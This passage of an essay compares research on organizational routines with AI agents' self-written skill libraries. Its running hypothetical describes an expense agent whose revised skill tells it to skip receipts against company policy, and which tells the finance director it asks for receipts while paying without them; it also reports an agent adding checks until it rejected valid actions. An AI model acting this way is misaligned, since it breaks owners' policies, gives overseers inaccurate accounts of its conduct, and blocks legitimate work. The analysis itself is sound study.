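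The pairs did improve. Egidi had hidden a test in the tournament by making deals 26 to 30 repeats of the first five. He compared the pairs with a program that played using all the information on the board and its partner's last move. The pairs matched one of the program's solutions in 50 of 160 hands over the first five deals and in 104 over the repeats. Many had changed their route by then, so they hadn't simply stored the first answer that worked.

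The artificial player also lets one see how far a personal rule depends on the partner's. Egidi worked through a deal with the 4♣ on the target and fixed in advance which card each player would try to place there:

| | Numberkeeper aims to place the 4♥ | Numberkeeper aims to place the 2♥ |
|---|---|---|
| **Colorkeeper aims to place the 2♣** | 6 or 7 moves | 4 or 6 moves |
| **Colorkeeper aims to place the 2♥** | 5 moves | Never finishes |

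A Numberkeeper who always goes for the 2♥ does well with one partner and, with the same rules, never finishes a game with another. The invented figures for models A and B show the same kind of interaction, in which the effect of the library depended on the model using it. This interaction also gives a precise meaning to Nelson and Winter's claim that an organization's memory isn't just the sum of its members' memories. To find out whether a pair can play, one has to put their two lists of rules together rather than read each separately.

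A routine for two people requires their habits to fit together, but a person can also stick to a familiar method when playing alone. In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) gave 480 people at an Italian folk festival in 2017 a version of the game in which one person plays both roles. The same strategy was best in each of the first 16 deals. After that the deals varied, and several players kept using the familiar strategy when the other would have taken fewer moves. Among players who had learned the first strategy well, those who explored needed fewer moves but more time than those who stuck to it. Among players who hadn't, exploring worsened performance.

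Wollersheim and Heimeriks tested whether anything a group has learned carries over when the group changes. They let 84 pairs practise a game, changed the roles and the goal, and ranked the pairs by how much money they then earned. They next combined the pairs into groups of four for a larger version of the game, matching strong pairs with strong pairs and weak with weak. The 21 strong groups used their resources more efficiently and chose more appropriate sequences than the 21 weak ones. Some advantage had therefore carried over to a new game with new colleagues, but because each pair stayed together inside its new group, that advantage could have belonged to the individuals or to the pair.

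### Replacing the members one at a time

A more direct test is to keep a group going while its members change. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell did this in 1961, using an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to drift. People judging alone typically said it had moved a little under 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell put newcomers into groups with confederates who said it had moved 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements they replaced one member with someone new, removing the confederates first, so the group eventually had no confederates left.

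The newcomers went along with the exaggerated estimates at first, and estimates stayed higher than normal for four or five rounds of replacement after the last confederate had gone. But they fell steadily, and in the end the groups reported what people see when they are alone. Jacobs and Campbell had expected the tradition to last longer. They concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary belief for long when each new member corrects it slightly from experience.

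Karl Weick and David Gilfillan thought this tradition had been too easy to erode because each person's own perception contradicted it. In their 1971 experiment, the members of a three-person group each chose a number without conferring, and the three numbers had to add up to an announced target. They could divide the work in many ways and still reach the target. Some groups started with a simple strategy and others with a complicated one that worked just as well. As new members replaced old ones, the simple strategy passed intact from one generation to the next, while the groups with the complicated one soon dropped it.

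In both experiments, practices outlasted the people who started them, but newcomers kept only some of what they inherited. A practice survived if it was no harder than the alternatives and nothing in the newcomers' own experience contradicted it. Later work in a simpler setting also found that learners' own beliefs shaped what was passed on. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had each participant learn how one quantity depended on another, then used that person's test answers to train the next. Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a documentation page for software that runs such experiments, reports that over time the knowledge reverted to what the learners had believed before they started.

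The filter doesn't reliably remove bad practices. In the experiment behind *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, costly practices that did nothing survived because a visual similarity made them look right to people. Feedback also matters. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* starts from the idea that people copy more and explore less when they can't easily predict a new method's results. Its subtitle states the finding that unpredictable payoffs slow the rate of change. An expense agent that gets no reports of the fraudulent claims it paid is in a similar position.

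Retelling can also add norms that the original lacked. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first participants read about invented creatures, some of whom were poisoned by purple berries. The text described this danger but didn't forbid anything. New norms emerged as people passed the story along chains of four generations. The shortcut in the expense agent's library developed in a similar way. The review step took an observation about twelve dinners, "asking took days and the manager approved anyway", and turned it into "do not ask".

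These chains differ from a change of model because each human newcomer had to reconstruct the practice from what others did or said, which let in their own expectations. A skill file reaches a new model word for word, so it can stay unchanged even if the model is replaced ten times. The human chains are more like skill evolution, where a model rewrites the file and the next rewrite starts from that version. If the comparison holds, a library that the agent keeps revising should drift towards what its current model tends to write, while an unrevised one should keep even its odder instructions, though the model might still ignore them.

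In the dark room and the number game, people were also replaced gradually, so newcomers could imitate those already there. When a company switches models, it replaces all its agents at once, and the new model has only the documents to work from.

### Surgeons with two hospitals, and a summer camp

Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to an exchange test is comparing how one person does the same job in two organizations over the same period. Many American heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania, adjusting death rates for how ill the patients were. A surgeon's patients at a hospital had lower adjusted death rates when the surgeon had recently done more operations there. Additional operations at other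 hospitals made no significant difference.

If practice simply improved the surgeon, it should have helped at whichever hospital the surgeon worked next. Better surgeons attracting more patients in general can't explain the result either, because the comparison is between the same surgeon's work at different hospitals. But the operations were not assigned at random, so the result could still reflect patients or referring doctors favouring a surgeon at the hospital where the surgeon's operations were going well.

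Huckman and Pisano's preliminary evidence pointed to the surgeon's growing familiarity with a particular hospital's resources. The surgeon learns how this anaesthetist works and where this theatre keeps things. That knowledge is of little use at another hospital, but it may well be in the surgeon's own memory, so the evidence doesn't show that the hospital holds the missing knowledge. In an agent, the equivalent would be a remembered fact about one company's portal, useless to the same model working for another firm.

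A summer camp provides the opposite case, in which the place stays the same but many of the people are new. In *Organizational Character*, Birnholtz, Cohen and Hoch (2007) studied a children's camp they call Poplar Grove, which closes for most of the year and then has to be restarted. Every summer differs from the last, but returning families recognize the same camp. The researchers' explanation is that an organization has a character, as a person does. Its members' dispositions to act have adapted to one another, and they persist as an ensemble. A new counsellor takes on a role already shaped by the other counsellors, the timetable and the children's expectations.

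The case is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much each of those contributes. Only some of the staff were new, and the returning staff could teach them. Returning children probably taught them too, since a child who remembers how the evening campfire goes will correct a counsellor who gets it wrong. Recognition is also a lenient standard, because a camp could keep the songs and mealtimes that every family would notice while the way staff handle a homesick child changed completely when the people did.

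### Do the individuals explain the routine?

Some scholars think that saying organizations remember hides the real explanation. Abel, Felin and Foss argue that nothing at the level of the organization can directly cause anything else at that level. They use a diagram from the sociologist James Coleman. Suppose a hospital adopts a checklist and fewer patients get infections. The checklist changes what a nurse sees and expects, the nurse acts differently, and many such actions add up to fewer infections. Abel and colleagues allow that an arrow drawn straight from the checklist to the infection rate may be convenient shorthand, but it leaves out the mechanism.

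They think the shorthand can mislead. Two firms might perform differently because different kinds of people chose to join them, and anyone who compared only the firms' routines would credit the routines with the difference. Poplar Grove is open to this objection. If the camp attracts and hires the same sort of counsellor every year, it could stay the same without storing anything. Managers also can't adjust a routine directly, and have to hire, persuade or pay people instead.

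The argument applies to agents with little change, because the skill library can lead to a wrongful payment only through the model, or at least through a decision the model made.

But even when a causal path runs through individuals, they may not be the source of a difference between organizations. Suppose two offices employ similar clerks, but only one office has a form with a box for the receipt number, and only its clerks ask for receipts. The form explains why the offices differ, even though the clerks do the asking. People who ask where a disposition lies usually want to explain this sort of difference, and Coleman's diagram can't identify its source without an experiment.

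In *The Endogenous Origins of Experience, Routines, and Organizational Capabilities* (2011), Felin and Foss borrowed from linguistics the argument that children know more grammar than the speech around them could have taught them, so they must supply the rest themselves. Felin and Foss argued that experience and repetition likewise can't explain which routines a firm develops, because the same experience is compatible with many lessons and something in the individuals has to select one.

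That is a good description of what happened to the expense agent in the spring. The agent could have learned from twelve honest dinner claims to ask the manager first, or to trust that one sales team. The model that ran the review step instead picked the rule "approve if the amounts match".

Three replies appeared alongside the paper. Winter rejected the charge that his and Nelson's theory treats people as passive products of their experience, and noted its roots in the study of skill. Pentland answered that research on routines already has a solid foundation in close observation of what people do, which shows participants producing new behaviour within a routine. Hodgson and Knudsen argued that Felin and Foss's demand for causes also applies to individual intentions. If intentions explain the routine, something must explain the intentions, and part of that explanation will be the habits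 people acquired in organizations they didn't design.

Hodgson and Knudsen's point seems the strongest of the three. It makes the explanation run both ways over time, from individuals to the organization and back, but it doesn't restore an organizational memory independent of people. The two sides also disagree less than the argument suggests. Felin and Foss always included interaction between individuals in what they wanted explained, and Egidi's players, whose personal rules only work in combination, are consistent with either view. *The Multiplicity of Habit* describes a line of research that takes this middle position, treating routines as interlinked individual habits.

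### Contributing, prevailing, constituting

The organizational evidence gives good support to the weakest of the three claims about locus, that stored practices contribute to how a group behaves. Newcomers to Jacobs and Campbell's dark room reported more movement than they would have alone, even after everyone who had planted the idea was gone. The surgeons' results depended on where they worked as well as on who they were.

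The evidence that practices prevail over instructions is thinner. Players in the card games sometimes followed a habit when another move was better, but nobody had instructed them to do otherwise, so this doesn't show habit overriding instructions. Cohen gives a closer example from Graham Allison's history of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet soldiers landing at Havana had orders to avoid detection by dressing as civilians. They put on civilian clothes, then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away. They obeyed the explicit part of the order and fell back on drill for what it didn't cover. An agent with a vague expenses policy and a specific shortcut could go wrong in the same way.

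The evidence counts against the strongest claim, that the stored practice constitutes the disposition no matter who carries it out. Both the exaggerated estimates and the complicated strategy that worked faded as new people arrived. Becker and colleagues cite a comparison in which the effect of written procedures also depended on the people already there. When French and German firms adopted the same international quality standard, ISO 9000, the French firms reproduced their existing lines of authority, while in Germany the standard strengthened the autonomy of skilled workers.

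An engineer can replace an agent's model while keeping its skill library, or delete the library while keeping the model. None of these studies could separate people's habits from their general ability in this way. Replacing a clerk removes some of both, and a hospital cannot erase a surgeon's memory of the building while keeping the surgeon's skill. The human evidence therefore probably understates how much behaviour a written library could carry from one model to the next, since the file can be copied unchanged. But that evidence gives no reason to expect two models to interpret the file the same way.

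## Why routines resist change, and whether saved skills do

In *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966), the historian Elting Morison tells the story of the artillery crew that paused to hold absent horses. In his version, the gun dated from the Boer War, trucks now pulled it, and two of the five men stopped work and stood to attention until it had fired. Morison had only heard the story from others, so it is more an illustration than evidence. It also doesn't explain why the pause stayed in the drill. The men may have gone through the drill without thinking, or they may have found the pause odd but seen no reason to argue with their sergeant. Or the army may have preferred crews that did everything the same way each time.

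Organizational theorists have developed versions of all these explanations, and another about practice. Some apply to a skill library much better than others.

### Automatic triggering

When two people share a routine, it is hard to tell whether they keep to it out of habit or out of consideration for each other. In Cohen and Bacdayan's card game, a player who dropped a familiar method would have confused their partner. Attanasi and colleagues ran a one-player version at the Italian folk festival, and several players still stuck to the familiar method when the other method was shorter.

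These players included some who had found the best method in nearly every early deal. They had no partner to confuse or colleague's interests to respect, so the persistence must have come from the players themselves. Attanasi and colleagues think that practised players watch for certain key cards, and that seeing one triggers the next move. But the practised method was also easier to discover, so some players may never have found the other.

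The psychologist Abraham Luchins had reported a similar effect in 1942, using water-jar puzzles. People practised filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. When they later had to measure 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3, many still used 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, although 23 − 3 is enough.

A skill library has a trigger too, since the model opens a skill file when its description seems to fit the task. Following the file's procedure can then make the model fail a task it would otherwise have got right. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran three agents on 486 office tasks, without skills and with each of three libraries. Across all the comparisons, 553 failures became successes when skills were added, and 324 successes became failures. Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, so chance accounts for some of the changes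 in both directions.

One of them then examined the logs of 81 cases in which agents had answered a question about US Treasury documents correctly without skills but incorrectly with them. In 59 cases, the agent had read the documents correctly without skills but misread them while following one. One question asked how much public-works spending had differed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent subtracted 407 from 549 and correctly answered 142. With skills, it followed a navigation procedure to the wrong figure and subtracted 407 from 949. In 14 other cases, the agent opened no skill file, and the one-line skill descriptions in its prompt were apparently enough to change the answer.

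Agents also copy from records that nobody has condensed into a skill. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store whole past runs and show the model those most similar to the new task. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. That alone would be weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks should have similar answers. But when the researchers replaced a driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones, it immediately drove better, so it had been copying its old mistakes too.

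A soldier needs many repetitions to learn a drill and may take years to lose it, but the description line that triggers an agent's skill can work the first time the model reads it and stops working when someone rewrites it. Whether the trigger works also depends heavily on the setting. In Tank and Nama's study, an agent running on OpenAI's Codex opened a skill file for at least 99 percent of the Treasury questions but for at most 1 percent of the spreadsheet tasks.

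### Truces

Nelson and Winter thought that routines also keep the peace between staff and supervisors, who want different things from the working day. Over time the two sides reach an unwritten understanding, which Nelson and Winter called a truce, about how much work is normal and what a supervisor will overlook. They argued that people hesitate to change a routine, even for the better, because others may take the change as a sign that the truce is over.

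Suppose the clerks in an insurance office settle 30 claims a day and their team leader doesn't ask about long lunches. A new form that saves ten minutes per claim would reopen the question of how many claims make a day's work. The clerks might resist it even if they have no objection to the form itself.

Nothing inside the expense agent loses out if someone deletes its shortcut for meal claims, but people around the agent might, and they may resist the change. With the shortcut, the sales team gets its dinner money on the same day. If the finance director deletes it in July, the sales team will complain, and the director may decide that the receipts aren't worth the trouble.

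The shortcut also differs in origin from Nelson and Winter's truces, which grow out of conflicts that both sides know about. When the agent's review step wrote "do not ask for an itemised receipt", it settled a matter between sales and finance without either of them noticing. So no truce protected the shortcut at first, though one could form later, once people had come to rely on fast payment. Benchmark tasks can't show how often such truces form, because nobody's work depends on the result.

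### The competency trap

A firm gets better at whatever it does often, and this can keep it from switching to a better method. Barbara Levitt and James March called this a competency trap in *Organizational Learning* (1988). A well-practised inferior method may beat an unfamiliar superior one on the first few attempts. The firm then goes back to the old method and never gets the practice that would have made the new one work better.

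In a simple model, a method's payoff is its potential multiplied by the firm's competence in using it. The old method has a potential of 0.60 and the firm's competence is 0.95, so its payoff is 0.57. The new method has a potential of 0.90, but competence starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.05 with each use.

| Use of the new method | Competence | Payoff | Compared with the old method | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
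| 1 | 0.50 | 0.450 | −0.120 | −0.120 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.495 | −0.075 | −0.195 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.540 | −0.030 | −0.225 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.585 | +0.015 | −0.210 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.630 | +0.060 | −0.150 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.675 | +0.105 | −0.045 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.720 | +0.150 | +0.105 |

The new method does worse than the old one in its first three uses, and the firm doesn't recover its losses until the seventh. If competence levels off at 0.95, as it did for the old method, the new one will eventually yield 0.855, which is 50% more than the old one. A manager who allows only three trials will see the new method lose every time and give it up just before it would have started to beat the old one. A firm that expects to do the job six times or fewer is better off keeping the old method, but a firm that will do it every week for years loses a lot by stopping after three trials.

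For an agent with fixed weights, the values in the competence column don't rise through repetition alone. A new skill that yields 0.45 the first time will yield about 0.45 the hundredth time unless something revises the file. So the trap, if there is one, lies in how the agent revises its skills. A system that accepts a new version only if it immediately beats the current one would reject the 0.45 draft, and so would never reach any better versions that might have developed from it.

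*SkillHEX* (2026) reports something similar in two existing methods for refining skills, which soon stopped producing improvements. The agent settles on a mistaken diagnosis of what went wrong, patches the skill to match, and then keeps refining the flawed patch. *SkillHEX* instead searches among several versions of a skill, including some that look less promising at first. This raised scores by up to 9.5 percentage points over the strongest earlier method on a set of 87 tasks.

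An agent can explore in this way more easily than a firm can. The expense agent could try a new procedure seven times on copies of old claims in one afternoon, and no employee would have to wait for reimbursement. It could also copy a finished skill from another agent and skip the learning period, provided the file contained everything that mattered. The agent might still use the skill poorly. In the *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests, enlarging the skill library had little effect in itself, but agents that adapted to new tasks had trouble using newly added skills.

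Practice does accumulate when developers train the model's weights together with its skill library. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four methods of doing this in six settings. They edited the skills without changing the tasks, and found that in five settings the models became more sensitive to such edits as training went on. In the worst case, rewording the skills without changing their meaning cut the success rate from 76.9 to 64.3 percent. The same model's success rate was 63.3 percent with no skills, so nearly all the benefit of the skills depended on their exact wording.

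Feng and colleagues also prove that if training always keeps the library that best suits the current model, none of the edits it considered can improve the final model. None of their own edits improved results beyond chance, but those edits only reworded skills, made them incomplete or cluttered, or made them wrong. Nobody had tried to write better skills. The experiment therefore shows that the models depended on their old libraries, but not that they would have done badly with better ones.

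### Selection for reliability

Michael Hannan and John Freeman, in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), explained how organizations could become rigid even if nobody resisted change. Customers, investors and staff favour organizations that deliver the same quality every time and can account for what they did. To do both, an organization has to reproduce its structure day after day, which makes it slow to change. Reorganizing is risky, even when the new structure would be better, because it disrupts what made the organization dependable, so the organizations that survive tend to be rigid.

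Saved skills aren't usually tested in this way. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, designers have built skill libraries to collect and reuse procedures with little effort, and almost no system checks a stored procedure again when an agent reuses it. A skill file can then last for years simply because nobody has looked at it. Its survival is therefore no evidence that the skill is reliable, even though it resembles the inertia that Hannan and Freeman describe.

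Developers who do manage their libraries face a version of the trade-off that Hannan and Freeman described. For example, Claude Code has a rule to edit its launch recipe only after a failed run, which is meant to avoid conflicting versions but also slows change.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, found another reason to go slowly. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write and use skills for difficult Python problems over 100 rounds. Their standard system retired a skill only after at least 100 uses, and only if it had clearly failed more often than it succeeded. One variant required only 20 uses and retired any skill that hadn't succeeded more often than it failed. The library shrank to two skills, and the agent ended up performing slightly worse than it had at the start.

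Twenty uses are too few to tell a bad skill from an unlucky one. The score is also crude, because it counts successes against failures without comparing them with how the model would have done without the skill. The model solved about 26 percent of these problems without skills, so a skill that raised this to 45 percent would help greatly but still fail more often than it succeeded. Waiting for 100 uses gives such a skill time to be useful before the rule removes it, but would also let a harmful skill run 100 times.

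### Routines that kept changing

These explanations can make organizations sound more rigid than they are. In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) set out to learn what keeps routines stable, and spent about 1,750 hours over four years with the student housing department of a large state university. Feldman chose annual tasks, such as hiring, budgeting and moving students in, because they seemed the least likely to change. But most of them were changing substantially.

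Whether a routine resists change depends partly on how finely one describes it. At first, people who wanted to work in the residence halls applied to each hall separately and could receive several rejections and several offers. Later they submitted one application, went through a central screening, interviewed at the halls that interested them, and received a single offer. One could say that the routine had changed, or that it had stayed the same because it still ran from application through screening and interviews to an offer. The same is true of a skill, because the rule "approve if the amounts match" could remain through ten rewrites of the file around it.

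Feldman traced the changes to the people doing the work. They changed a routine when they felt that the last result fell short of what they wanted, or noticed that it had made something new possible. The changes did not require a crisis or new technology. Feldman studied a single department and deliberately picked tasks that left people some discretion, so a tightly controlled payroll office might look quite different.

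Skill evolution follows the same loop, in which a review of past results changes the procedure. The housing staff compared results with their ideals, so even a routine that worked could disappoint them. The expense agent's review step, by contrast, uses a log in which every fast approval looks like a success. A human clerk might have become uneasy around the twelfth dinner without a receipt. An agent that revises its skills only after visible failures could therefore be more rigid than Feldman's housing staff, even though it can rewrite a file in seconds.

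### Clutter and forgetting

An agent can also get worse with use without being rigid, through clutter or forgetting. Clutter is the problem if the expense agent has six overlapping skills for meal claims and opens the wrong one. Forgetting is the problem if it can't close the books in December because a clean-up process archived a skill unused since the previous December. Deleting old skills reduces clutter but makes forgetting more likely.

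Xiong and colleagues tested agents that store every run in memory. A medical-records agent that did this answered 13.0 percent of questions correctly, compared with 16.9 percent for the same agent with a fixed set of 100 examples. A driving agent succeeded 32.5 percent of the time with every run stored and 40.5 percent with a fixed set. When the researchers stored only runs that matched the known right answers, the medical-records agent's score rose to 38.9 percent and the driving agent's to 50.9 percent. Each memory still held more than a thousand records, so the earlier low scores came more from the quality of the records than from their number. However, a deployed agent seldom has known right answers to check its runs against. When a language model judged which runs to keep, the driving agent scored 37.0 percent, less than the 40.5 percent it scored with the fixed set.

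*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with skills. One agent kept every skill it wrote over five rounds of command-line tasks. Another saved a skill only after it passed several checks, including trials on separate tasks.

| Round | Skills, all kept | Tasks solved | Skills, checked first | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
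| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The rise and fall in the third column is suggestive, though with only 50 tasks each percentage could be off by about 15 points, and the skills came from the same tasks that produced the scores. On 200 shorter tasks, the unchecked library of 179 skills still scored higher than three hand-written skills (65.5 versus 57.5 percent), and the checked library scored 69.0 percent. Clutter in a library therefore seems to do more damage when a task has many steps.

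It may also matter that Shang and colleagues put the whole library into the model's context. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead let agents choose which skills to open. As the library grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent, yet the agents solved 36.4 percent of tasks with the small library and 39.3 percent with the large one. Jiang and colleagues also found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10 percent of runs, but this figure doesn't measure rigidity because it combines following a skill too mechanically with not following it.

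The main result in *Library Drift* is that a managed skill library can help an agent a great deal. The share of test problems solved rose from 0.258 with no skills to 0.584 with the standard rules for retiring skills and a limit of 50 active ones. Zhang and colleagues never ran a library without limits, so the result doesn't show how much clutter in an unmanaged library would hurt performance. Doubling the limit to 100 skills made little difference to the average gain, although results varied more from run to run.

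Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on forgetting in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*. They gave an agent room for 30 skills, removed the least used when space ran out, and had it learn algebra, then geometry, then number theory. New skills gradually pushed out older ones. A version that merged similar skills and protected useful ones scored 1.6 to 1.8 points higher on algebra at the end. In a separate test with saved strategy notes, scores on old tasks fell from 83.9 to 81.6 percent after the agent moved on to new ones. The model's weights stayed fixed, so changes to the notes probably caused this small loss.

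Yu and colleagues saw a larger effect when an agent kept rewriting its whole workflow to handle complex customer-service tasks. It kept adding checks that each made sense in some difficult case, until the workflow rejected valid actions. With GPT-5.1, the final version solved 41.8 percent of simple tasks, compared with 52.8 percent when the researchers reminded the model of the original workflow's purpose at each rewrite. This was the opposite of a rigid routine, because the agent changed its procedure too readily and lost what the old one did well.

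An owner can restore a forgotten skill from a backup, or delete an unwanted one so that the next session runs without it. People can't do either with a habit. Even if the artillery officers had ordered an end to the pause, the two men would have had to practise firing without it. But choosing what to delete is harder than deleting it. When Xiong and colleagues used known right answers to decide, the medical-records agent's score rose from 38.9 to 42.9 percent while its memory shrank from 1,012 records to 248. When they let a language model judge which records had been useful, a network-security agent's score fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. A deleted skill may also still affect the agent through later skills that it wrote with the deleted one in view. Shang and colleagues use this to explain why removing eight harmful skills recovered only about 2 of the 12 points their agent had lost.

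## How practice departs from written rules, and which of the two a skill file is

Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, concluded from field studies of workplaces that people usually work in fundamentally different ways from those in their manuals, training programmes and job descriptions. Organizations still tend to rely on those documents when they try to understand or improve the work. An owner who reads an agent's skill files to learn how it works, or deletes one to change how it works, similarly assumes that the agent does what the files describe.

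It isn't obvious whether a skill file belongs with the written rules or with the practice that departs from them. Like a manual, it is a text that guides whoever reads it. But the expense agent wrote its shortcut from its own practice, and the shortcut contradicts the company's official policy.

### The mechanic and the poster

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, drew one version of the distinction in 1974. If someone asks a manager how they would handle a complaint, the manager's answer is their espoused theory. Their theory-in-use is what governs their behaviour, and it may differ from that answer and be something they can't put into words. *Chris Argyris*, an introduction to this work, quotes a comparison between theory-in-use and the grammar of speech. An observer has to work out a person's theory-in-use from what they do, just as the observer would work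 out the grammar from the person's sentences.

The expense agent could easily show the same gap. Suppose the finance director asks it in June how it handles a €180 dinner without an itemised receipt. The shortcut's description covers processing claims, not answering questions about them, so the agent may answer without opening the file. It has the expenses policy in its system prompt and replies that it would ask for the receipt. An hour later a real claim arrives, and the agent loads the shortcut and pays without asking for the receipt. This can happen without the agent hiding anything, because the model had the shortcut in its context when it processed the claim but not when it answered the question.

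Argyris and Schön were describing individuals. In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Feldman and Pentland proposed a different division for routines, between the general idea of a routine and its performances. They defined a routine as a "repetitive, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions" involving several people.

In a university department, for example, everyone has a rough idea of how hiring works: the department advertises, draws up a shortlist, interviews and makes an offer. Feldman and Pentland call this idea the ostensive aspect of the routine. The performative aspect is what particular people do on particular occasions, such as this March's search, when a train strike forced the panel to interview one candidate by phone. People use the idea to guide each search and to explain afterwards what they did. The searches also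 maintain the idea and can change it. If panels keep interviewing by phone, people will eventually think of phone interviews as part of how the department hires.

A written procedure is separate from both the idea of a routine, called its ostensive aspect, and the performance of it. Some researchers had equated the ostensive aspect with official rules, and the same two scholars corrected them in 2005 with an example from a car dealership, which Matsubayashi (2025) retells in *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*. A mechanic laughs while explaining that management put up a poster that reads "The customer is always right." The mechanic's own understanding of how to treat customers is part of the routine, and nobody could learn it from the poster, which is an artifact.

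The ostensive aspect has proved hard to define. Matsubayashi notes that researchers have treated it variously as a general concept, a formal structure and each person's own understanding. In 2016 Feldman largely abandoned the original definition and turned to "patterning", the process by which actions come to form a pattern. That approach suits agents well, because software can record an agent's actions, but nobody knows how to observe an agent's idea of a routine, if it has one.

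In *Designing routines*, Pentland and Feldman (2008) use the distinction to warn against the "folly" of designing artifacts while hoping for patterns of action. Drawing on a failed software implementation, they argue that work consists of what several people do and varies from one occasion to the next, but that people who design a program or a procedure tend to think they have designed the work itself. A company makes this mistake if it writes a careful SKILL.md file and considers the handling of receipts settled. Pentland and Feldman recommend that designers instead start from the sequences of action that could occur, including the steps that software carries out.

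One can take this warning too far. D'Adderio (2011), in *Artifacts at the centre of routines*, criticises theorists for treating artifacts either as dictating what people do or as hardly mattering. D'Adderio agrees that a procedure isn't the routine, since people often modify or ignore procedures. But in D'Adderio's studies of manufacturers, procedures built into software did shape the work. Practice repeatedly moved towards the procedure, then departed from it, and then people brought the two back together.

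Skill files may well steer agents more than posters steer mechanics. The mechanic can laugh at the poster because years of dealing with customers have taught a different lesson. The expense agent's model has no such experience, so it has only texts and its general training to go on. That training is a large exception, though, because a model trained on a great deal of writing about accounting may already tend to handle receipts in its own way.

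### A copier with a misleading error code

In the 1980s the anthropologist Julian Orr studied the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. Xerox had given them manuals of decision trees, which directed them from test to test without explaining what each test was for. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells Orr's research and quotes a technician's own account of one repair.

The copier contained four parts called dicorotrons, which controlled the electric fields that did the copying. In earlier machines, a short circuit in a dicorotron could burn out a circuit board, so Xerox introduced a sturdier board. A short now tripped a switch in the power supply instead. The machine crashed and displayed error code E053 when it restarted.

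The manual's entry for E053 listed several components to replace, but left out the dicorotrons. A technician who followed it could spend hours fitting new parts while the copier kept crashing. The storyteller and a colleague looked for the fault for four hours. They eventually ran the machine long enough for a second code, F066, to appear with the first. The entry for F066 led them to check the dicorotrons, and they found a dead one. After they replaced it, the copier ran normally.

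The technicians still used the manual, and its entry for F066 was correct, but nothing in the E053 procedure would have led them to it. They found it by letting the machine fail repeatedly and treating an intermittent code as a clue. Colleagues who heard the story could then go straight to the dicorotrons.

Researchers at Xerox's own laboratory thought that such departures had saved the company's business. When a decision tree ran out of tests, the last resort was to replace the whole machine, and technicians who did so would have lost Xerox its customers. Managers still defined good service as following the manual. Brand describes a technician who wrote no notes in the manual, in case they suggested nonstandard service, but carried a separate cheat sheet for difficult faults.

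Stories like this probably make improvisation look better than it was, because technicians had less reason to tell colleagues about a clever idea that wrecked a machine. Xerox later got better evidence that the technicians' knowledge was worth having. It built Eureka, a database where technicians recorded tips under the headings problem, cause and solution, and other technicians and engineers checked each tip. One solution begins "Contrary to what we have been taught". In a trial in France, the developers compared 40 technicians who used Eureka with 40 similar technicians who didn't. After two months, the Eureka group was spending about 10 percent less on parts and 10 percent less time on each service.

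So people can get some benefit from writing practice down. But a Eureka tip recorded the cause of a problem as well as the remedy, and it named a technician whom readers could call. The expense agent's shortcut names nobody and doesn't explain why the claims behind it were safe to approve. In that respect it is more like Xerox's decision trees than the tips technicians wrote to make up for them.

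### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

Departures from written rules can also lead to deaths even when they make sense to everyone involved. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were on a legitimate flight, and an American AWACS radar plane was monitoring the area. Scott Snook, an army officer who reconstructed the events in *Friendly Fire* (2000), found no single blunder that could explain them. Much of the explanation lay in the working habits several groups had developed.

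The orders for the no-fly zone required other aircraft to stay out until fighters had searched it by radar. Helicopter crews often went in earlier, because their usual first stop was a base just inside the border. The F-15 pilots, who knew the written orders, expected their aircraft to be the first in the zone that morning.

Aircraft entering the zone were also meant to change radio frequency. The helicopters customarily stayed on the old one, so they and the fighters couldn't hear each other. The helicopter crews had also been using the identification code for flights over Turkey on both sides of the border, so when the fighters queried them for the code used over Iraq, they got no valid answer.

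The AWACS controllers had grown used to helicopters disappearing from radar behind mountains and didn't follow them closely. When the lead F-15 pilot first reported a radar contact, a controller replied that there was nothing there on the scope. The two pilots flew past for a closer look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and fired.

Snook attributed this to practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. The people who wrote the rules planned for a day when every unit's actions would affect every other's. On most days the units barely affected one another, so the rules seemed excessive and each unit adapted them to its own job. This worked for about three years. When the units finally depended on one another, each acted as though the others were still following the original rules.

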